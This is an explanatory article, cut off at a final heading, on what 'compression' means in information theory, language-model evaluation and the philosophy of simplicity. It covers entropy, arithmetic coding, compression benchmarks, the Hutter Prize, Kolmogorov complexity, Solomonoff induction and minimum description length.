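# The meanings of compression in machine learning and in human preferences for simplicity

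## What a code is and what a claim of compression must specify

In its original engineering sense, compression means writing data in fewer symbols than a plain record would take. Claude Shannon developed its mathematical theory in 1948. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have since applied the word to much more than files and telegraph messages, and it no longer has a single meaning.

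Two everyday uses of the word show the difficulty. People say that a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, compresses the internet. *I am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin) puts the training text at tens of terabytes and the finished model at on the order of gigabytes, yet the model can supply specific facts from specific web pages. People also say that they like theories that compress the facts. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites Johannes Kepler, who turned two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws.

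Training the language model produces a file of numbers that nobody can read or use to recover all of the original text. Kepler's laws fit on an index card, and an astronomer can use them with a few measurements of a planet's orbit to work out its positions again. The remark about theories is also partly about people, since it mentions what they like. A measurement that supports one of these statements may be irrelevant to the other.

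### Bits, codes and probability

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and gave the example of a relay with two stable positions, which can store one bit. N relays can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states. A code is a table that pairs each symbol with a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. A symbol's code length is the number of digits in its codeword.

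The simplest codes use codewords of equal length. To distinguish M symbols, such a code needs log2 M bits per codeword, rounded up, so four symbols need 2 bits each. This wastes bits when some symbols occur far more often than others. Telegraphers reduced this kind of waste by sending a single dot for the common letter E and longer signals for rare letters such as Q, X and Z. But codewords of unequal length can make a message ambiguous. If A is 0 and B is 00, a reader who receives 00 cannot tell B from AA. Prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, avoid this ambiguity.

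Shannon's own example, which Chandak (2026), in *Source Coding and Lossless Compression*, also works through, is a source that emits four letters, each independently of the last, with these probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits | Probability × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 0.375 |

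The last column adds up to 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 for the equal-length code, so a message of 8,000 symbols will take about 14,000 bits instead of 16,000. The original message can still be recovered exactly. For example, the string 01101101110 can only be split into 0, 110, 110, 111 and 0, which decodes to ACCDA.

The lengths in the table follow from the probabilities. An outcome of probability p takes about −log2 p bits to encode, or equivalently log2(1/p). A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3, and a one-in-a-thousand event needs about 10. Chandak derives the formula from three requirements for a measure of surprise. Rarer events should score higher, a tiny change in probability should not make the score jump, and the scores of independent events should add up. Since the probabilities of independent events multiply, the measure has to turn multiplication into addition.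 Only the logarithm meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

Averaging this cost over everything a source can produce, with each outcome weighted by its probability, gives the source's entropy:

H = Σ p log2(1/p)

The entropy of the four letters is 1.75 bits, and the code in the table averages exactly that many bits per letter. Shannon proved that if a reader must be able to recover the message exactly, no code can average fewer bits than the entropy, but some codes come as close to it as one likes.

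The formula includes "about" because each codeword must be a whole number of bits long. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits per flip, but a code for single flips must use at least 1 bit for each. Chandak therefore codes the flips in pairs. Two heads in a row, which has probability 0.64, gets a 1-bit codeword and the other pairs get 2 or 3 bits, so the average falls to 0.78 bits per flip. Coding longer blocks brings the average closer to the 0.72-bit limit.

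A code's efficiency depends on how well the probabilities it assumes match the data. If the four letters in fact occur equally often, the code in the table uses (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits per symbol, more than the 2 bits of an equal-length code, which ignores frequencies. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) gives the general rule that writing data from one source in the best code for another takes, on average, the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the sources. Here the divergence is 0.25 bits per symbol. Better predictions of the next symbol therefore give shorter messages.

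Entropy also yields a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Shannon imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, 0s and 1s equally likely, while noise flips one digit in a hundred. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. But the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and somebody would have to send another 81 bits a second to point them out, so the line conveys 919. If the noise were so bad that the digits received had nothing to do with the digits sent, half of them would still match by luck, and the line would convey nothing. The general formula subtracts from the entropy of X whatever uncertainty about X remains for someone who knows Y:

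I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

This quantity is now called mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about the other. It is zero when the variables are independent, and it is the same whichever variable is known.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible label. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right ones on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next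 word from the words before it. Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text.

Good results on the training examples prove little, since a lookup table could produce them. Developers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on data that played no part in the training. Models usually fail to do this because they overfit, fitting the accidents of their examples along with the pattern. A curve that wiggles enough can pass through every one of a dozen noisy measurements, but the wiggles will make it a poor guide to the thirteenth.

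The preference for simplicity is much older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the most common wording of Occam's razor as "entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity." In ordinary terms, the razor favors the simpler of two theories that explain the facts equally well. "Simpler" can mean having fewer and more concise principles, or positing fewer kinds of thing in the world, and these two aims can conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune to explain disturbances in the orbits of other planets, they added an unseen body to the solar system, which let them avoid complicating the laws of motion.

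### Five questions to put to any claim

None of this settles what somebody means by "compression" on a given occasion. Five questions do most of that work.

1. What does the compression shorten?
2. In which description language does one measure the length?
3. Must the original come back exactly?
4. Does the total include the cost of the model or decoder?
5. Is the claim about a fact, a preference, or a norm that somebody ought to follow?

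A claim of compression must specify what gets shorter. Kepler's laws shorten Brahe's catalogue, but as Queloz and Beckmann point out, a stenographer could also have shortened it by copying it out in shorthand. The laws exploit regularities in how planets move, while shorthand exploits regularities in how astronomers write, so only the laws help predict where Venus will be next month. A claim must also distinguish the length of the theory or model itself, L(M), from the length of the data written with its help, L(D|M). A large neural network can make L(D|M) very small while L(M) stays huge. Queloz and Beckmann use "model compression" to mean keeping L(M) short, but engineers usually mean shrinking a network after training, by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them. Hurwitz and colleagues set that work aside as a fundamentally different question from how to learn through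 compression.

The length of a description can be measured only after choosing a description language, which is the code or programming language used to write it. Chandak gives the sequence 480, 479, 478, 479, 479, 480, 480, 481, 480, in which each number differs from the last by −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely. Written as a list of three-digit numbers, the sequence seems to need many bits. Written as a starting value and a list of changes, it carries the same information but needs only log2 3, or about 1.6, bits for each entry after the first.

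In logic, a single connective, the Sheffer stroke (↑, "not both"), can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest, but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for practical reasoning, though a real advance for anyone studying the structure of logic. How simple a theory is therefore depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Similarly, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, depends on the programming language. Simplicity may be relative to a language in learning too. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes training as partly a search for a description language that gives the data short codes. If that is right, what is simple for a network could differ from what is simple for a person because they have ended up with different languages. In any case, *Atomic Units of X* (2026) argues that a compression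 ratio is meaningful only when reported with its units.

Lossless compression, as in a zip file or a PNG image, shortens data so that the original can be recovered bit for bit, and entropy sets the limit on how much it can shorten the data. Lossy compression discards some detail to make the file smaller. Conklin's example is a phone photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes up about 3 as a JPEG, with no difference that a casual viewer would notice. Lossy compression needs a stated measure of loss, because without one the best method would be to delete the file. The MP3 format drops sounds that people cannot hear, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whole signal. One can also choose a target and count as loss only the discarded information that would help predict it, as the information bottleneck does.

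A language model can be used for either lossy or lossless compression. In a talk summarised in *Intro to Large Language Models* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model's parameter file as "like a zip file of the internet". The summary also calls the compression lossy, although zip files are lossless. "Lossy" is a fair description of the weights alone, but the model's next-word probabilities can also drive a lossless code, which recovers a text exactly. Even the word "loss" is awkward for a language model. A JPEG that showed something absent from the photograph would be defective, but Kyunghyun Cho argues in the blog post *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* that the matching discrepancy in a language model, where text absent from the training data gets a high probability, is central to generalisation. Cho also calls this discrepancy hallucination.

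The size of the decoder is the easiest thing to leave out of a claim of compression. Hurwitz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, the standard program gzip compresses 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, and the leading entry in a public benchmark, which uses neural networks, compresses it to about 97. Both totals include the size of the program. If they didn't have to, a contestant could put the whole gigabyte in the decoder and send an empty message.

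The four-letter code has the same problem on a small scale. It saves a quarter of a bit per symbol over an equal-length code that the receiver already has. Even if sending its table took only the nine digits of its codewords, the message would have to run to 36 symbols before the saving made up for the table. Minimum description length, a rule for choosing between models, takes this overhead into account by minimising L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. People who say that a language model compresses the internet are counting the weights, since the weights are the compressed object, but people who use the model to compress one new article to a few kilobytes may well leave out the gigabytes of weights on the receiver's computer.

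Suppose one theory takes 200 bits to state in some agreed language and its rival takes 300. We need separate evidence to know whether scientists prefer the shorter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey of 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics, almost all of whom replied that simplicity played a role in their research and was a desirable feature of economic theories. Their replies are good evidence that they prefer simplicity, or at least say they do. To argue that people ought to believe simpler economic theories, one would also need evidence that such theories are more often true, which the survey does not provide. Convenience might be enough to justify a more modest norm, that scientists should adopt the simpler theory just as a working tool.

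Queloz and Beckmann's explanation of the human preference for simplicity mixes these levels. People constantly have to judge whom to trust and learn from, and an expert can demonstrate or teach a few clear principles far more quickly than many special cases. That pressure would favour short theories even if they predicted no better. They add that simple models are less likely to mistake noise for pattern, a reason that does bear on truth. A network trained for accuracy alone doesn't have to demonstrate expertise or teach, and Queloz and Beckmann expect such systems to drift towards accurate models that people cannot read.

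In machines, too, a simple result is weak evidence of a preference for simplicity. A trained network may compute a function with a short description because its training favours short descriptions, or because hardly any other function fits the data. Inspecting the function cannot show which explanation is correct.

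## Compressing text by predicting it

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns these probabilities into a lossless code. It produces one codeword for the entire message, so it rounds up to a whole number of bits only once rather than at every symbol.

### From probabilities to bits

The coder represents a message as a number between 0 and 1. It starts by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens (words and word fragments) that could come first, in proportion to the probabilities the language model gives them. The coder keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, runs the model again to get probabilities for the second, and divides the remaining interval in the same way. After the last token, it writes just enough binary digits to identify the interval that is left.

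Suppose the message is "the cat sat" and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The position of each token's share depends on an ordering of the vocabulary that the sender and receiver have agreed on. Say that "the" has the first half of the interval, "cat" the second quarter of that half, and "sat" the fourth eighth of that quarter.

| Token | Probability | Interval left | Width | Cost in bits |
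|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| sat | 1/8 | 11/64 to 12/64 | 1/64 | 3 |

Every binary fraction that begins 0.001011 lies in the last interval, so the coder sends the 6 bits 001011. A worse model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/8 would leave an interval 1/512 wide, and the same message would take 9 bits.

The receiver needs a copy of the model to decode the message. The digits 001011 stand for 11/64, which falls in the first half of the interval, so the first token must be "the". The receiver's program then runs the model on "the" and divides that half exactly as the sender's program did. Since 11/64 falls in the share for "cat", that is the second token. The program repeats these steps until the message ends.

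Intervals seldom line up this neatly with binary fractions. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through a four-letter message for which the digits 0101 are still ambiguous, so the coder has to add three more. But with exact arithmetic the whole codeword is never more than 2 bits over the ideal length, even if the message runs to a million tokens. The ideal length is

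code length = Σ −log2 p(token | the tokens before it)

Developers train language models by minimising this sum. For each token, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and adjusts the weights to lower the average. Researchers call this average the log loss or cross-entropy. Most software uses natural logarithms, so a reported loss of 2 per token equals about 2.9 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. In the example, the better model uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, while the worse one uses 3 and has a perplexity of 8.

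The loss of a finished model measures L(D|M), the length of the data for a receiver who already has the model. It doesn't include the length of the weights. Delétang and colleagues describe a way to avoid sending the weights, which they call prequential coding. The sender starts with an untrained network, encodes a stretch of text, trains the network on that stretch, and then encodes the next one. The receiver starts with the same untrained network, decodes the first stretch, and repeats the training to get the same weights. The full length of the message is then the sum of the losses on each stretch, measured before the network trains on it, plus the length of a short training program. The drawback is that the receiver must repeat the entire training run.

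A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding the letter b to a text makes the compressed file k bits longer, one can treat 2^−k as the probability of b. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to fill in the missing right halves of photographs. The results from gzip and from a large language model were both incoherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

### Text models on pictures and sound

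Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data unlike anything in their training. They assembled a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech, then cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and had each model compress every chunk separately. One of the models was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. The four conventional programs used for comparison, including PNG for images and FLAC for lossless audio, had the advantage of working on whole files. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size.

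| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, a model of text, compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The general-purpose LZMA2 also narrowly beat both formats, so they were not very hard to beat on this data.

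Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns in the early part of a chunk and uses them to predict the rest, without changing its weights. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, could not do this, and it more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, where the total includes the model. At 2 bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the text it was compressing took up only one. By this measure, the small network is the best compressor of text in the table and Chinchilla is by far the worst. LZMA2 is the best for images and speech. A larger model can make up for its size only on a larger body of data, and Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of text had its own best model size, beyond which extra weights made the total larger.

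The result for sound has not held up well on other recordings. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same approach to music, birdsong and other audio, and FLAC compressed better in nearly every setting, even when the size of the language model was not counted. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold, while the language model shrank them about fourfold. For text, however, a compressor that uses neural networks ranks first even on the public Wikipedia benchmark that counts the size of the program.

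### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

If a model needs fewer bits for a text, is it also better at answering questions, writing programs and solving mathematical problems? Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, looked for an answer in 31 public models with between 1.3 and 72 billion weights. They measured compression in bits per character:

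BPC = −log2 p(text) / number of characters

Different models split the same text into different tokens, so bits per token would not have been a fair measure. "The cat sat" has 11 characters, counting spaces, so the two models in the earlier example use 0.55 and 0.82 bits per character.

Huang and colleagues collected at least about 100 million characters of text for each of three areas, using web pages for general knowledge, program code for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They chose recent text so that the models were less likely to have trained on it. They then compared each model's bits per character with its average score on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line as bits per character fell. On average, a model's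 score was about 3 percentage points away from the straight line fitted to the results.

The correlation depended on matching the text to the test. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general knowledge with compression of code. They also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics result. Those models scored better than their compression predicted, and a statistical check suggested that they had been trained on some of the benchmark material. This could count in favour of the compression measure, since it revealed scores that looked too good, but it also means that the published correlation describes only the remaining models.

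Later work has confirmed the general pattern, but not always a linear relationship. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models built for programming and found no clear correlation, partly because models often failed for superficial reasons. One model returned 136 empty answers on a single benchmark. Xuyang and colleagues therefore gave every model a little extra training in how to format answers, which cut the 136 to 1. They also tested more programming languages and tasks. Bits per character then correlated strongly (−0.956) with the logarithm of the score. On this curve, the same small reduction in bits goes with a larger gain in score for a strong model than for a weak one. The fit was weaker for single tasks and for the database language SQL.

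The broadest recent test supports Huang and colleagues. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on compressing 7,000 text samples from July 2026 and on answering the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to rank higher on MMLU (rank correlation −0.884).

Model size alone could produce much of this agreement. Tan and colleagues found that a curve based only on a model's number of weights accounts for 91.5% of the differences in compression. Larger models also usually do better on tests, so a correlation across models of very different sizes is little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

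Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) kept model size fixed in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 versions of a model with a billion weights, varying the training data and the training task, and then fine-tuned each version, training it further on examples of the jobs it was to do. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether the one with the lower perplexity before fine-tuning also performed better afterwards. It did in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the job, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

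That failure occurred partly because ordinary perplexity favors versions trained to predict the next token. Only some of the versions were trained that way, while others learned to fill in deleted stretches of text or to do a mixture of both. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on deleted stretches instead, the version that scored better on this measure was the better one 61% to 70% of the time. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using a single loss to compare models trained on different tasks, but weaker evidence against using one to compare models trained on the same task. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) also found that clear differences in perplexity disappeared after fine-tuning, but its models had only 16 million weights.

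There is less evidence about chatbots. Developers make a chatbot by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further on instructions and good responses. This training can make the model more useful but worse at predicting an arbitrary web page. Huang and colleagues excluded chatbots because they are no longer general-purpose compressors. The base model's bits per character might still predict the quality of the finished chatbot, and Huang and colleagues cite some early evidence of this for mathematics, from a single family of models.

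### The claim that compression is intelligence

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, has offered prize money for compressing text since 2006. The Hutter Prize, described in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, challenges contestants to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. Anyone who beats the record by a given percentage receives that percentage of €500,000. The compressed size includes the decompressor, which must run in about 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record in September 2024 with 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original.

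In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's list of questions and answers, Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that an agent has to predict what its environment will do in order to act well, and that better compression means better prediction. For example, a thousand digits that start 14159 look random, but somebody who recognises them as the decimals of π can shorten them and predict the next one, which somebody who sees no pattern can't do.

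Another of his examples is a Wikipedia passage about web documents, with twelve words missing. A reader who knows no English could fill a few of the gaps by copying nearby words. English grammar helps with "represented", counting helps with "two", and "attribute values" requires some knowledge of web documents. Each kind of understanding makes some words more predictable, so they take fewer bits to encode.

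Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression for a narrower purpose in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he was trying to explain rigorously why a model can learn useful things from unlabelled data. According to a written summary of the talk, *Ilya Sutskever*, his central claim was that compression gives this unsupervised learning a mathematical foundation, as statistical learning theory does for learning from labelled examples. Accepting that claim does not require believing that intelligence consists of compression.

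Critics reply that someone must choose what to compress before compression can begin. *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay that the forum LessWrong rejected because its author had used AI to polish the writing, accepts the mathematics but points out that every coding theorem starts from a given set of models or programming language. Kepler's laws compressed Brahe's observations, but Brahe first had to decide that the positions of planets were worth recording, and Newton later had to come up with universal gravitation, a concept that appears nowhere in Brahe's tables. On this view, much of what people admire as intelligence lies in choosing the problem and inventing the terms needed to state it.

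Somebody chooses the text that a real model compresses, and the choice matters, as Huang and colleagues found when they paired mathematics tests with ordinary web pages. A defender can fairly answer that Hutter's ideal agent needs no such choice, because it compresses everything it has ever observed.

The same essay objects that acting is different from predicting. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, predicts observations by Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. A separate part, the planner, searches possible actions for those with the highest expected reward and does not compress anything. Two chess programs could predict an opponent's moves equally well even if one played to win and the other to lose.

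Hutter does not dispute this. In his answers, he names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, and he relies on decision theory to turn predictions into actions. The slogan that intelligence is compression is therefore stronger than the position of the idea's best-known advocate. That leaves the weaker claim that good prediction is necessary for intelligence and perhaps the hardest part of it.

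The essay rejects even that. Its example is an enormous table that lists a good response to every possible situation. The table doesn't seem intelligent, and a short program that gave the same responses would not obviously be more intelligent. By Hutter's informal definition, the two are equally intelligent because they achieve the same goals. Compression matters instead for how a learner could acquire good responses. Whoever wrote the table would have needed to know the right response to every situation in advance, whereas a learner that finds a short rule in a limited number of cases can apply it to new ones.

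A more practical objection is that two models can have the same loss but different abilities. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. In a text of a million tokens, 1,000 might depend on getting a calculation right. A model that can do the calculations might save 5 bits on each of those tokens, or 5,000 bits in total. A model that has only learned the writers' punctuation habits might save 0.005 bits on every token, which also adds up to 5,000 bits.

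*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks, especially when the loss is close to its minimum. Larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, and models kept improving on those tasks with further training after their loss had stopped falling.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. This conflicts with the 2022 finding about size. The disagreement may be partly because the 2022 differences were largest near the minimum of the loss, where the loss hardly changes and so can't distinguish models. Neither finding supports comparing the losses of models trained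 on different data, as models from different companies usually are.

### What an evaluator can learn from the score

A compression score is useful for testing base models because it requires no questions, answer keys or human judges, and the models do not have to follow instructions. It also requires little text. In one area that Huang and colleagues examined, the correlation between compression and test scores stopped improving at around 3 million characters.

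The evaluator needs some protection against models that have memorised the text, which the Hutter Prize gets by counting the size of the decompressor. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that this rule excludes modern AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes scoring models on text that people write after the models are finished. Tan and colleagues similarly collect newly published text and leave the model's size out of the score, though they warn that copies of some documents may have been online earlier.

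A model's overall compression rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. In Tan and colleagues' results, Google's Gemma-4-31B has the best overall rate, 6.00% of the original size, and leads on news and encyclopedia articles, but one of Alibaba's Qwen models beats it on papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. After allowing for overall performance, Tan and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model compresses code and how well it compresses news. Someone choosing a model for programming should therefore test it on code.

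The length of the test documents can also change which model ranks higher. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed text near the start of scientific papers slightly better than Qwen3-8B did. Between 16 and 32 kilobytes into the papers, it was behind by 0.37 percentage points because it gained less from the text it had already processed.

A base model's score is at most a rough guide to how well a chatbot or an agent that carries out long tasks will perform, so the finished system has to be tested too. Evaluators should also check what a published "compression" score measures. *Compression Hacking* (2025) extends the phrase "compression as intelligence" to measures of the geometry of a model's internal representations, which don't count the bits needed to encode a text.

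Bits per character also doesn't measure how simple a model is. Gemma-4-31B takes up about 63 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, and none of that counts towards its 6% score. The score would be the same whether or not a short program could reproduce what those weights compute.

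## Shortest descriptions and Occam's razor

One way to measure how simple a thing is, whatever model someone uses to predict it, is to ask how short a program could produce it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min length(p), over all programs p that print x and stop

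In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string, because the program has to contain the whole string and a command to print it. The third is random except that it has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and that regularity alone allows it to be compressed to about 7,200 bits. The digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute any number of them.

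Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are not enough short programs for all of them. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

### The choice of programming language

A string's shortest program may be longer in one programming language than in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

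|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, suppose an interpreter for B, written in A, takes up 50,000 bits. Putting the interpreter in front of a B program makes it run in A, so a string's complexity in A is at most 50,000 bits more than its complexity in B. An interpreter for A written in B limits how much greater the complexity in B can be. The constant depends on the two languages but not on the string.

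A constant of 50,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but for strings of 20 bits the constant can determine which ones count as simple. For any language A and a messy string such as 01101000110101110010, we can define a language B in which the one-bit program 0 prints that string and every other program is an A program with a 1 in front. The shortest program for any other string is then one bit longer in B than in A, while the messy string needs only a one-bit program, which makes it simpler than twenty 0s in a row. The theorem still holds for A and B, with a constant of a few dozen bits.

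The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that it matters whether the languages or the string are chosen first. If someone fixes two languages, the difference in description length per bit shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but if someone fixes the string and then picks the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". Scientists who compare two theories face the second case, since the theories are fixed and fairly short. If one theory takes 200 bits to state and the other 300, a change of language could make the second theory the shorter one.

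### Why no program can compute it

We can't reliably find K(x) by running every possible program in turn, starting with the shortest, until one prints x. The search may get stuck on a program that runs forever, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance.

No other method can compute the complexity of every string either. Suppose a program of 1,000,000 bits could do it. A programmer could add about 1,000 bits of code that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least 2,000,000. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than 2,000,000 bits. But the extended program is only about 1,001,000 bits long and prints the string, so the string's complexity cannot be as high as 2,000,000. The original program therefore cannot exist.

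People can compute only an upper limit on K(x). A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so K(x) is no greater than their combined length. Nobody can be sure in general that a shorter program doesn't exist. For instance, gzip compresses the digits of π little better than random digits, although a short program can print them. Researchers who estimate Kolmogorov complexity with an ordinary compressor are measuring code length in that compressor's description language.

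### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction. Imagine feeding a computer a program chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular program of 10 bits is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves it. The probability that the computer's output will begin with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

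This is Solomonoff's prior. To predict the next bit after x, one compares M(x0) with M(x1). After a thousand repetitions of 01, a program that keeps alternating is usually shorter than one that alternates exactly a thousand times and then does something else, so the prediction strongly favours 0. Programs that output 1 next still count, but with less weight.

The guarantee comes from a general property of weighted mixtures. If a mixture gives a hypothesis weight w, it assigns any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns. Encoding the data with the mixture therefore takes at most log2(1/w) more bits than encoding it with the hypothesis. A rule with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2^−100 or more, so Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about 100 more bits to encode the sequence than a predictor that used the rule from the start, however long the sequence is.

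*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, gives a similar limit for random sources. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to no more than K(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence. For a source with a complexity K(μ) of 100 bits, the limit is about 69. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must approach zero over an endless sequence.

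The guarantee covers only sources that a computer could simulate. The 100 bits also depend on the programming language, and might be 50,100 in an inconvenient one. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so nobody can run it.

### Minimum description length

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen proposed a practical version of the idea, called minimum description length (MDL). In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) state its principle broadly as "the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of it." To make the search possible, MDL replaces general-purpose programming languages with more limited ones, such as a code for polynomials. It will therefore miss some regularities, as any method that a computer can carry out must.

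In its simplest form, MDL minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. Grünwald calls this a two-part code and writes H, for hypothesis, in place of M:

L(H) + L(D|H)

A sender who describes a dozen noisy measurements with a straight line needs few bits for the line but many to correct its errors. A wiggly curve that passes through every point needs no corrections, but its twelve coefficients take many bits to describe. The total is usually shortest for a curve of intermediate complexity.

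The two-part code has a close connection to Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data:

P(H|D) = P(H) P(D|H) / P(D)

Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums:

−log2 P(H|D) = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D|H) + log2 P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis minimises −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D|H). An outcome of probability p has an ideal code length of −log2 p, so these two terms are L(H) and L(D|H). The hypothesis with the shortest two-part code therefore has the highest posterior probability, provided the code for hypotheses matches the prior P(H).

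Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Giving one hypothesis a code 10 bits shorter than another's means treating it as 1,024 times more probable before seeing any data, and the mathematics provides no reason to do so.

Grünwald rejects the common claim that MDL is a special case of Bayesian statistics. Many useful models are plainly false, such as spam filters that treat the words of a message as unrelated. A strict Bayesian who puts a prior on such models is certain that one of them is true, while a user of MDL claims only that they give short codes for the data.

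### A thousand tosses of a coin

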